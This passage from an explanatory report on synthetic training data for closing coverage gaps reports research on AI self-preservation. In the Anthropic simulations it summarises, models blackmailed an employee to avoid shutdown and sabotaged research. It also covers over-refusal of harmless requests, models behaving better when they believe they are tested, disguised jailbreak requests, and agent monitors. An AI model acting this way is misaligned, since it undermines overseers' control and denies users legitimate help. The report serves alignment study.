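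The zones also predicted failures on real screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test made from professional software, accuracy averaged 11.3 percentage points lower for targets in the weakest fifth of each model's grid than for targets elsewhere. Shifting screenshots so that a target moved into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, and moving a target out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point.

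To test whether missing data could cause blind zones, they trained two models on artificial examples with some screen positions removed. The smaller model, Phi-3.5-Vision, was 77% accurate when positions were removed by horizontal coordinate and 79% when they were removed by vertical coordinate, but only 54% when the removed patch was defined by both. Moving training examples into the empty patch raised accuracy to 82%. The developer's shortage of Swahili examples with tools that act is also a gap defined by two properties together, language and tool type.

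The benefit was much smaller on real data. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images, scored 50.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro before extra training and 59.5% after training on about 101,000 real examples. Adding examples made by randomly cropping and padding some of the screenshots raised the score to 60.4%. Adding the same number of examples, but with their targets moved into the model's blind zones, raised it to 61.5% instead. About half of the gain from the extra examples therefore came from aiming them at the blind zones. The ranking was the same in all three repetitions.

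When Li, Sun and colleagues move an icon, they know exactly where the correct click is now. The developer can similarly take a Swahili question about a medicine from plain chat and switch on the ordering tool, but the right response may change because the assistant now has to ask about allergies before ordering. Translating a conversation from English can also change the right response, and the translated text may be mistaken for native writing. Someone who knows the new cell has to check each altered example.

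### Writing examples for missing features

A developer can ask a generator for Swahili conversations about medicines, but will tend to get the most obvious ones. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise way to decide what to ask for, called FAC Synthesis, after feature activation coverage.

The method uses the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text, called activations. These are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so only a few features are active for any one text, and people can often tell what a feature stands for. The method then has five steps:

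1. The researchers run two sets of texts through the model, the training set they want to improve and a large reference set from the same field. They record which features each set activates.
2. Another model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly, describes what they have in common and decides whether the feature matters for the task. For a detector of harmful requests, it kept a feature that responded to questions about whom to rob and rejected one that responded to the word "According".
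3. The method lists the relevant features that the reference set activates and the training set doesn't. These are the missing features.
4. For each missing feature, a generator writes a few texts from the description. The method picks one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, then shows the generator both and asks for more like the first.
5. The autoencoder processes the new texts, and the method keeps only those that activate the feature strongly enough.

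Coverage is the number of relevant features that the training set activates, divided by the number that the reference set activates. If the reference set activates 800 and the training set activates 600 of them, coverage is 75% and 200 features are missing.

Li, Wu and colleagues found that coverage correlated at 0.95 with performance at detecting harmful requests. They then filled 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features, and performance rose each time. Writing more examples for the same features helped much less. This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the coverage themselves.

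On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, training on 2,000 of their examples gave about the same win rate as training on 300,000 from a rival method called Magpie. That rate was only about 21% against GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that was also the judge. In detecting harmful requests, training on their examples gave a score of 62.6, against 58.8 for the best rival generator and 49.6 for the full set of human-labelled data. Results varied by about four points between runs, so only the lead over the human-labelled data is clear. Early results on mathematics and programming were weak, which the researchers attribute to taking features from only one of the model's layers.

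*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, applies the idea to safety training. It assumes that a model learned many harmful concepts in pretraining but hasn't connected them all to refusing. A judge model reads the features' descriptions and selects the features relevant to safety. Those that existing safety data never activates get priority. For each feature, a generator writes a direct request and several disguised versions of the kind people use to get around refusals. It then writes a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't.

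The resulting examples activated 99.74% of the target features. Safety examples written without targets left many features uncovered, and drawing more examples from an existing safety collection covered the rarer ones only slowly. High coverage is expected because the method discards any example that misses its feature, so the effect on behaviour matters more. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, whose training also included 50,000 general examples in every case.

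| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 generated for target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted examples gave nearly the same accuracy as 120,000 real ones. But accuracy here is calculated by giving equal weight to needless refusals and successful harmful requests. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the targeted examples improved accuracy only by reducing needless refusals, and harmful requests succeeded slightly more often. On this evidence, a developer that cares mainly about preventing harm would have little reason to prefer the targeted examples.

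Both methods can find a gap only if the model has a feature for it, so they miss concepts that the model never learned, just as the cells miss kinds of request that nobody thought of. This is a bigger risk in languages with little training data. *Qwen-Scope* reports that features identified in English for toxic text worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. FAC Synthesis also needs a reference set, which the developer doesn't have for unattended tasks in Swahili.

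The cost depends partly on whether the developer has to train the autoencoder itself. *Qwen-Scope* includes ready-made ones for seven models.

### Leaving out the strangest examples

A generator can also start from real examples that have few neighbours. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) do this for images with BRIDGE, a method they present in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*. They train an image model without labels for a while, then measure each training image's distance from its 100 nearest neighbours in the model's representation. They choose 500 images that differ from one another from those between the 75th and 99th percentiles of distance. An image generator makes five variants of each, and training continues on the enlarged set. They repeat the cycle until a collection of about 10,000 images has roughly doubled.

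They leave out the top 1% because it contains damaged files, bad crops and pictures that the generator can't vary faithfully. Liang and colleagues removed extreme outliers from their radar data for a similar reason. BRIDGE scored an average of 42.3% across seven image-recognition tasks, compared with 35.5% for choosing images at random and 34.3% for choosing the most isolated ones.

The experiment is clearer evidence for avoiding the extremes than for aiming at sparse areas. Starting the range at the 1st or 50th percentile instead of the 75th made almost no difference. Every version of the range also spread out its choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of spreading from that of cutting off the top. In another test, making a balanced collection uneven changed the score by only 0.1 points, and BRIDGE then raised it by 11.1 points. The method may therefore have helped for reasons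 other than repairing the imbalance.

Laitenberger and colleagues explain the role of the extremes with a simple model of what one generated example is worth:

expected value = ρb − (1 − ρ)λ

Here ρ is the chance that the example is faithful, b is the value of a faithful one, and λ is the harm done by an unfaithful one. As examples get rarer, b rises but ρ falls. The researchers didn't measure these quantities. The numbers below are invented for the developer, with λ set to 2.

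| Unattended tasks in | Value of a correct example | Chance of being correct | Expected value | Expected value if reviewers remove the wrong ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 1 | 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Portuguese | 2 | 85% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Swahili | 4 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Correct Swahili examples are worth the most, but unreviewed ones are the worst purchase in the table. Review changes the ranking, but the developer has to pay for it and will discard 60% of the examples it generates.

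### When the generator has the same gap

The main objection to synthetic data is that a gap in the assistant's training is often also a gap in the generator's. Both learned mostly from the web, so both will be weak in a language that is rare there.

Miranda and colleagues tested this across languages. They had ten models generate training examples in six languages, then trained 240 smaller models on the results. They scored each generator on the quality of its text and the performance of the models trained on its examples, with zero as the average. Every generator scored at least 0.89 in German, but nine of the ten scored below zero in Arabic. They suspect that the amount of each language in the generators' own training data explains part of the difference. If so, the developer should expect worse results in Swahili than in Arabic. Using a larger generator did not reliably help, as Llama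 3.1 with 70 billion parameters ranked ninth, behind a Gemma 3 model with four billion.

The mistakes are also hard to see. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of medical text, warns that a generator can write fluent text that includes a made-up reason to avoid a drug or a treatment that doesn't fit the case. Rare conditions are the hardest to write about because the generator was trained on the fewest examples of them, but they are also the ones for which people most want synthetic data. A test set from the same generator won't reveal the problem because it contains the same mistakes.

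Generated text also tends toward the typical. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, training on it reduces the natural variation in what a model writes, and more variation is lost if each generation of models learns from the last. *RXSynth* (2026) is a collection of buggy Java programs generated from real examples, called seeds. Its generator systematically shortened the larger seeds. A developer generating unattended tasks should therefore compare their length with that of real tasks. If real tasks take 40 steps and the generated ones take 12, training on the generated ones won't teach the model what the developer needs, even if every conversation is correct.

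BRIDGE shows how well synthetic data can work when the generator doesn't share the gap. Laitenberger and colleagues' generated images scored 41.5%, about the same as the 40.7% for real images held back from the training set. Their generator had already been trained on a separate collection of images, so it could supply what the small training set lacked. With a different image generator, the score fell to 35.0%, about the same as choosing images at random. By the last cycle, between 34% and 45% of the images they chose to copy were themselves generated, and the team used no filter to prevent this.

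### Real examples as a check on generated ones

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) prove in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* that, for a simple linear model, more synthetic data can't separate the correct behavior from a consistent error in the synthetic data when a cell has no real examples. Suppose a developer has no real examples of Swahili refunds, and in its generated examples the assistant approves refunds of up to 80 dollars without asking a manager. The correct limit might be 80, or it might be 50, with the generated examples consistently 30 too high. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and a million more generated examples wouldn't change that. A few real examples, or the company's written policy, would show which limit is correct.

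Their analysis also shows how many generated examples to use once some real ones exist. In the simplest case, where the model is estimating a single average and generated examples are no noisier than real ones, the best share of generated examples in the mixture is:

share = σ² / (2nδ²)

Here n is the number of real examples, σ² is the variance of their random noise, and δ is the generator's consistent error. If the result is 1 or more, any number of generated examples helps. If δ is a fifth of σ, the formula gives 1.25 for 10 real examples, so the developer can add any number of generated ones. For 50 real examples it gives 25%, or about 17 generated examples, and for 500 it gives 2.5%, or about 13. Generated examples are therefore most useful when real ones are scarcest, but the developer also knows least about δ then. The formula is only a rough guide for a large network.

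Ba and colleagues used this to choose among generated examples. They keep a small set of real, correctly answered problems and estimate whether a training step on each generated example would improve the model's answers to them. From the most helpful examples, they choose those that add something new. They tested this on 4,096 generated solutions to mathematics problems, 65% of which had passed a correctness check. Training on 128 solutions chosen this way gave a score of 87.3%, compared with 85.2% for solutions chosen only for variety. The team also had 2,048 real training examples, so the experiment shows how to choose well in a cell that already has data.

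Another remedy is to generate text from trusted documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, had a model extract 312.7 million separate facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, check each one against its passage, and then write text about one fact at a time. Methods that give the generator a whole passage, without specifying which facts to include, tend to omit minor people, table rows and exact dates. The fact-by-fact text covered 85.1% of a sample of the articles' facts, compared with 73.0% and 77.0% for two whole-passage methods.

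The benefit was largest for obscure subjects, and there was none for the most popular ones. After training, a model with seven billion parameters answered 38.2% of questions about subjects with the fewest page views, compared with 32.5% for either rival method. Leaving out the check against the passage barely changed the results, lowering the score on one test from 5.63% to 5.49% and on another from 29.80% to 29.77%. In a sample inspected by hand, 94.1% of the extracted facts were right, so there were few errors to catch. The same model also extracted and checked the facts, so it may have repeated its own misreadings. The evidence is therefore stronger for starting from a source than for checking facts against one afterwards.

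The developer can apply this to its refund policy and to official medicine leaflets by listing every rule and requiring at least one example for each. These documents describe what the assistant should do, but not how a customer in Nairobi would ask. *RXSynth* similarly concludes that generating more examples from the same seeds can't create kinds that the seeds lack, and recommends collecting more real seeds from poorly covered areas first.

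People should therefore probably spend their time on the requests and have a model draft the responses. The evidence is mixed. Miranda and colleagues compared generators that answered existing requests, translated English ones or invented their own. In Arabic, their best generator scored 0.80 when it answered existing requests and 0.03 when it invented them. In Indonesian, the same generator scored 0.05 when it answered existing requests and 1.19 when it invented them. The developer should try each method on a small batch before choosing.

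The invented developer has four examples of Swahili questions about medicines with the ordering tool and wants 100. It pays two Swahili-speaking pharmacists to write 96 requests based on what customers have asked them, leaving out names. A model drafts the responses from the medicine leaflets, and the pharmacists correct them. This saves time if they have to change five of the first 30 drafts, but if they have to change 20, the model has the same gap and the pharmacists should write the responses themselves.

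## Repairing behaviour with data from outside the gap

When the problem is how an assistant behaves rather than what it knows, examples from outside the cell being repaired sometimes work better than examples that belong in it. So far the invented developer has looked for examples that belong in the cell, and its budget rules assumed that each cell mainly needs its own data. The fullest account of using outside examples this way comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix a gap in the safety training of its Claude models.

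### A gap in Claude's safety training

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes simulations in which models from several companies worked as agents, using software tools with little supervision. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The paper notes that Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

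Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why the Claude 4 models did this:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless rewarded the behaviour by accident.
2. Claude generalised badly from the rest of its training, such as the part that builds its abilities.
3. The safety training had a gap. Claude never learned how to act in such scenarios, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

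They now think the third explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of this data was ordinary chat, with no examples of an assistant using tools. That had been enough while people mostly used models for chat. On the invented developer's grid, this data would fill one column and leave the other three nearly empty.

Without relevant training, the model seems to have treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and AIs in science fiction often behave badly. In one test that fits this account, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a simulated research project more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the name. It still sabotaged the project fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

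The rest of the evidence is less direct. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and so did stories about well-behaved AIs. Both improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good responses. A model without the new data also improved during that stage, which Kutasov and colleagues take as evidence against the first two explanations. But the experiment they describe used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and left out the reinforcement learning that builds abilities, so it tests the first explanation better than the second.

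### Ten thousand near-copies of the test

The team first tried to repair the behaviour with examples from the gap itself. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant resisted, some 30 million tokens, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

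They then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the responses. While generating each response, they gave the model an extra instruction, for instance to be open about its uncertainty, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, and they removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of conversations, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. The best instruction cut the rate to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

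The next dataset was much less like the test. In its conversations, the user faces the ethical difficulty and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains what the decision depends on, and suggests involving other teams. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the tests as the 85-million-token set.

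Distance from the test probably doesn't explain all of this saving. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from the first set of near-copies. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the near-copies, so the saving may come from the rewriting as much as from the change of subject.

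The repair could also build on the model's existing concept of blackmail. Before the repair, a model that chose blackmail often acknowledged in its reasoning that its plan could count as blackmail, then went ahead. Advice about a power grid could therefore change how the model acted on what it already knew, but such advice could not teach the developer's assistant that the company's refund limit is 50 dollars.

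For medicine orders, the developer should improve the responses before buying more. A hundred conversations in which the assistant asks about allergies and tells the customer why would probably teach it more than several hundred in which it only asks.

### The risk of training on the test cases

Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards, but they see blackmail as one sign of a much broader failure. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test could stop the blackmail without fixing that failure, and the test would then no longer detect it. In their experiments, training on near-copies reduced misbehaviour on the tests they resembled but not on a separate automated assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of that assessment.

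Anthropic has released two models that trained on near-copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which came after Anthropic had changed its methods. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. The newer methods haven't removed the broader problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in other simulated settings and found new ones in models from several companies, including later Claude models.

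### Tools that the assistant doesn't need

Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or none. In one repair, the team kept the requests unchanged but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still looked little like the blackmail scenario.

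Models trained on a mixture of the original and altered tasks improved faster on the tests. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that this reduced misbehaviour substantially, while its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". It is probably safer to plan for the smaller effect.

The invented developer could copy this with little work. It could take some of its Swahili chat examples and add a list of tools for tracking parcels and booking couriers, which the customer's question doesn't call for. The right response stays the same, so a pharmacist doesn't have to check it again, as one would if the developer switched on the ordering tool in a conversation about medicines. The altered examples may teach the assistant not to behave differently just because tools are present, but they can't teach it to issue a refund.

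### Breadth, maps or principles

Anthropic's results bear on a disagreement about how to prepare a model for situations that its developer can't list. One view, which draws on experience with image recognition, is that developers should train on a much broader range of situations, varying both the decisions a model faces and their contexts. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. It may fail on a fork with six, and is even more likely to fail on a two-tined wooden fork seen from below. Training a model on chat and then letting it run a business would be closer to the case of the wooden fork.

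Critics reply that nobody knows which dimensions matter for something like honesty, whereas tines are easy to count. A model could learn to be honest only when someone can check, and every example in a broad dataset might fit that rule. Adding dimensions also spreads the same number of examples more thinly. And invented dilemmas are often easy to spot, so a model may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 simulations give this worry some support, since a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

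Engineers who test self-driving cars use a more systematic version of the same idea. They list dimensions such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and divide them into buckets. They generate random scenarios in each bucket, then record how often they have tested it and how often the car failed. When they find a failure, they vary its details to see how far the problem extends, and collect training data for the full range of scenarios where the car fails instead of the single case. For an AI agent, the dimensions might include its incentives to misbehave, its role and how much harm it could do.

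The engineers usually start with pairs of dimensions and leave larger combinations to chance. This would help the invented developer, whose grid has 240 cells but only 128 pairs of values (60 of topic and language, 48 of topic and setting, and 20 of language and setting). Each example covers three pairs, so 60 well-chosen cells are enough to cover them all. This works if failures depend on no more than two properties. But the earlier search found a failure in Chinese requests for a sequential list about future technology, which suggests that some failures depend on three.

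Like any written grid, this one leaves out whatever nobody thought to list, and for an agent that runs a company for months the list might never stop growing. The case for using the grid on a model's values rests on the analogy with cars, and no experiment like Anthropic's supports it yet.

The third position is to teach the principles and let the model work out the cases. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec, the description of how it should behave. The simplest experiment used two copies of a small Llama model. One copy's documents attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that expressed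 those preferences, so the conversations alone couldn't explain any later difference between the copies. Afterwards the first tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

They then tried the method on simulations like Anthropic's. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in ordinary chat, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. Training on both the documents and the chat examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Chat examples with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48% and 14%. With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach a given rate.

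These results have limits. The chat examples came from outside the gap, but the documents covered its central theme. The spec drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain at length why fear of being shut down can distort an AI's judgement. The saving in examples doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. In the second Qwen model, a large enough set of examples with written reasoning did as well as the combination, with both close to zero.

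Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They lengthened a spec of five rules either by adding the reasons for each rule or by dividing each rule into many subrules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but adding reasons did more to stop the models from misinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

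*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported that adding positive writing about AI to a model's early training made it behave better, and that the benefit lasted through post-training. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI tested documents from that work on a model similar to its o4-mini and found much weaker effects. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, a second on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then went through training in reasoning.

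On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In chat tests, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did about as well as the one that had read about well-behaved ones, and neither did worse than the third copy. In tests with tools, the three copies' averages didn't differ significantly. The documents seem to have made the subject more prominent to the model without teaching it which behaviour to adopt.

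OpenAI's documents included the AI's reasons for its choice, so the reasons don't explain why Anthropic's results were better. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues likewise found that documents alone worked much less well than documents combined with matching examples. This would mean that principles help a model interpret examples but don't replace them.

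The effects of training on examples can also extend well beyond the subjects of those examples without such documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios chosen to develop beneficial traits, and reported improvements on dozens of tests outside the subjects covered in training. A combination of methods is probably the best approach for developers at present, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from documents, well-reasoned conversations and varied reinforcement learning tasks added to one another.

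### Both sides of a refusal

The effects of training can also spread further than the developer wants. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B, an open model, refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They instructed the model to refuse a large set of harmful requests and used a second model to check that it did. After one attempt, 19.88% of the requests still had no acceptable refusal. A developer would normally drop these requests, which may include the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.20%. López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim that recovering these requests made the final model better.

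Training on the refusals raised the share of propaganda requests that the model refused from 9% to 85%. It also cut unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests from 26% to 0.1%. But the model now refused 74% of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, up from 2%. This new gap arose because the training data had many examples of when to refuse but didn't show when not to.

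To repair this, the team wrote pairs of requests on the same subject. In one pair about Australia's refugee policy in 2020, the harmless request asks what role the border force played, and the harmful one asks for an argument that the force acted maliciously. The team added about 5,000 of the harmless requests, with answers, to the training data. On new pairs, the model's rate of wrongful refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while its rate of correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%.

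Another of their comparisons shows how local the effect was. The training data already included 5,000 general harmless conversations, and the table gives the share of requests the model refused after training with and without the harmless twins.

| Type of request | Without twins | With twins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful half of new pairs | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| Harmless half of new pairs | 53.0% | 4.6% |
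| Other harmless requests that sound dangerous | 13.2% | 13.2% |

After training on the general conversations, the model refused half of the harmless twins. Training on the twins corrected nearly all of these refusals but did not help with harmless requests on other subjects. All the experiments concern one topic, but the improvement on the harmless twins also appeared in a second model and was many times larger than the differences between repeated runs.

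It isn't clear why training on advice about ethical dilemmas also affected blackmail, while training on harmless twins had no effect on other subjects. The advice gave reasons and the twins mostly showed a single boundary, which may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models and training methods. Until someone compares the two directly, developers should assume that teaching a model a boundary in one topic requires examples from both sides of it in that topic.

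### Rare violations and their harmless twins

The same pairing can help with failures that rarely appear in existing records. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a monitor, a separate model that reads each action an AI agent proposes and decides whether to allow it, ask a question or stop it. They describe each violation along four dimensions: the rule the agent broke, the mistake it made, the resulting harm, and the source of the pressure to misbehave.

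They had language models write 512 new unsafe trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work). They chose 328 because the monitor had made mistakes on similar cases, and the other 184 because the existing data had too few examples of a category. Ecologists choose where to survey for similar reasons, sending people where predictions are poor or records are few.

Each unsafe trajectory has a harmless twin that is identical up to the violation and then differs in one element, such as a permission or a recipient. If the monitor raises an alarm on any of the shared steps, it stops the harmless twin as well. It can tell the two apart only by judging the action where they differ. In the invented developer's case, the assistant might look up an order, confirm the customer's identity and prepare a refund in both versions. In the harmless version it sends the money to the card used for the order,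 and in the unsafe version it sends it to an account number that it found in a forwarded email.

With the new data, the share of violations involving a misleading report grew 7.9 times, and the share in which the pressure came from the agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. A log of customers' requests would be a poor place to look for the stored-memory violations, because nothing in the request is wrong. Environmental harm and faulty company policies still had almost no coverage.

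Adding the pairs improved every measure, with the monitor catching more violations and interrupting less harmless work. However, the pairs seem to make up about a third of the trajectories in the monitor's reinforcement learning, and Gu and colleagues removed them all at once. Their test therefore can't separate the effect of covering rare categories from that of the twins or of simply having more data. Versions of GPT-5.6 wrote the tasks, produced the trajectories and reviewed them, so any category that the model tends to overlook would probably still be missing.

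### What a survey leaves unchanged

Ecologists also use records from one valley to predict what lives in another. Surveying the first valley doesn't change the population of the second, so they can check the prediction by visiting it later. The developer has no such fixed population to check against, because training on data from outside the gap can change the model's behaviour inside it.

An example's value to the developer therefore includes the good or harm it does in other cells. Each round of training also makes the developer's map of failures out of date, even in cells for which the developer bought no data.

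The developer could start by buying a small batch of examples and testing how far their effects reach. Suppose it uses 300 of its 10,000 examples for conversations in which the assistant explains to customers why it won't say that it has cancelled an order until the system confirms the cancellation. It trains on them, then probes all 240 cells again. In this invented case, false claims become much rarer in English, Spanish and Portuguese, even for topics that the new examples never mention, but stay as common as before in Swahili. The assistant also starts saying that it can't confirm cancellations that did go through.

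The developer should then stop buying data on false claims in the first three languages. It should buy Swahili examples for the cells that didn't improve, and pair each conversation about an unconfirmed cancellation with one in which the system has confirmed the cancellation and the assistant says so.

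## Checking that a gap has been closed

After the invented developer trains on its new examples, it needs to know whether the assistant now behaves as intended in the cell. The usual check is to set aside a random sample of the examples before training, then test the model on it. This works if the examples represent the requests the model will receive, but otherwise the test has the same bias as the training data. About 83% of the developer's Swahili chat examples are machine translations, so about 83% of a random tenth will be too. An assistant that understands translated Swahili but not the Swahili customers write could pass easily.

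### Records from another source

Ecologists have measured how misleading such a test can be. In *How citizen science could improve species distribution models and their independent assessment*, Matutini, Baudry and colleagues (2021) modelled where nine amphibian species live in western France, using sightings mostly from volunteers. For an internal test, they set aside a random 30% of these sightings. For an external test, they used data from a separate programme whose volunteers visited each site at least three times in a season and also recorded which species they didn't find. The researchers left out sites that nobody had searched thoroughly and added surveys of their own.

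Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a place with the species above a place without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The internal score was higher than the external score for every species, by between 0.05 for the marbled newt and 0.21 for the spiny toad. Nearly all the models passed the usual threshold of 0.7 on the internal test, but only four of the nine species had models that passed on the external test.

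The best model also differed between the two tests. Matutini and colleagues built versions with and without a correction for where volunteers tend to look. An uncorrected version scored best on the internal test for six species, while the corrected version scored best on the external test for seven. The differences in score were small, but the resulting maps differed enough to lead to different conservation decisions.

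A separate source doesn't guarantee a fair test. Before filtering, the external data mostly favoured the same models as the internal test, because those volunteers also worked near cities and their own homes. The developer would have the same problem if it bought its test conversations from the contractors who wrote its training examples. Correcting the test data can also make the test easier. The score for the marbled newt rose from about 0.6 on the raw external data to 0.81 after Matutini and colleagues filtered the data and added known absences in squares of city and treeless cropland, which even a poor model can rank below a pond as newt habitat.

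Sampling covers only 18% of Canada's combinations of temperature and rainfall, compared with 62% in the United States. Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide*, modelled about 700 Canadian land vertebrates with and without corrections for uneven collecting. The uncorrected models did best when tested on sightings set aside from the same database, but every correction improved the results when the models were tested on species lists from national parks and on experts' range maps.

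The internal test penalises corrected models because it counts places without sightings as places without the species. Most of northern Canada has no sightings, so a model that correctly predicts black bears there loses points. The park lists are stronger evidence for the corrections than the range maps, since experts may draw those maps partly from the same sightings.

However, the external tests only ranked the models and didn't show that the best one was good enough. On average, the uncorrected models predicted 18 species per square, while one correction predicted 46 and another predicted 127. The last scored best on both external tests, but it made the far north about as rich in species as the south, which Wightman and colleagues consider unrealistic. The developer therefore needs to set an acceptable failure rate as well as compare the new version of the assistant with the old one.

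### Holding out blocks and cells

If the developer has no second source, it can keep whole blocks of data out of training and test on those. Ecologists do this because nearby places resemble each other. A model trained on one pond may do well at another 200 metres away by relying on local peculiarities. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) recommends dividing data into blocks by region, period, herd or family of related species. In its simulations and case studies, random splits underestimated the models' errors, and blocks gave more accurate estimates. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) reports the best results from also leaving a buffer by dropping training data close to the test block.

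The developer could treat each writer's requests as a block. If two pharmacists wrote the new Swahili requests, it can train one copy of the assistant on the first pharmacist's requests and test it on the second's, then train another copy the other way round. As a buffer, it would remove translations and close variants of the test conversations from the training data.

Holding out a whole cell shows how the assistant copes in a cell with no training data. For example, the developer could train a copy without any Swahili refund examples and test it on Swahili refunds. The result helps to decide whether other empty cells need their own examples, but it probably underestimates how well the assistant handles a cell that the developer has filled.

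Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose a compromise between random and block splits. They simulated forest biomass in part of the Amazon, so they knew the true value everywhere, and trained models on points that were scattered, clustered or entirely outside the area. Random splits made the models look more accurate than they were when the points were clustered, and block splits made them look less accurate when the points were scattered. Their preferred method measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then chooses test groups that are about as far from the remaining training points. Its accuracy estimates were reliable except when the model had to predict for an entirely new region, where they were too high. For such cases, they advise limiting accuracy claims to places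 similar to the training data.

The developer could measure how similar each logged request is to the nearest training example, then choose test conversations with the same range of similarity. If some requests are unlike anything in the training data, the developer should treat the assistant's behaviour on them as unknown.

### What a small random sample is worth

Linnenbrink and colleagues consider all these splits substitutes for a probability sample of the area, which alone gives an unbiased estimate. Such a sample can be small. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that the error of any collection's average is exactly:

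error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that the collection includes, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity measured, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being included. If conversations in which the assistant failed are slightly more likely to enter the collection, ρ is slightly above zero. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero.

A random sample of m items from a large population has a typical error of σ / √m. Setting the two errors equal and solving for m gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate:

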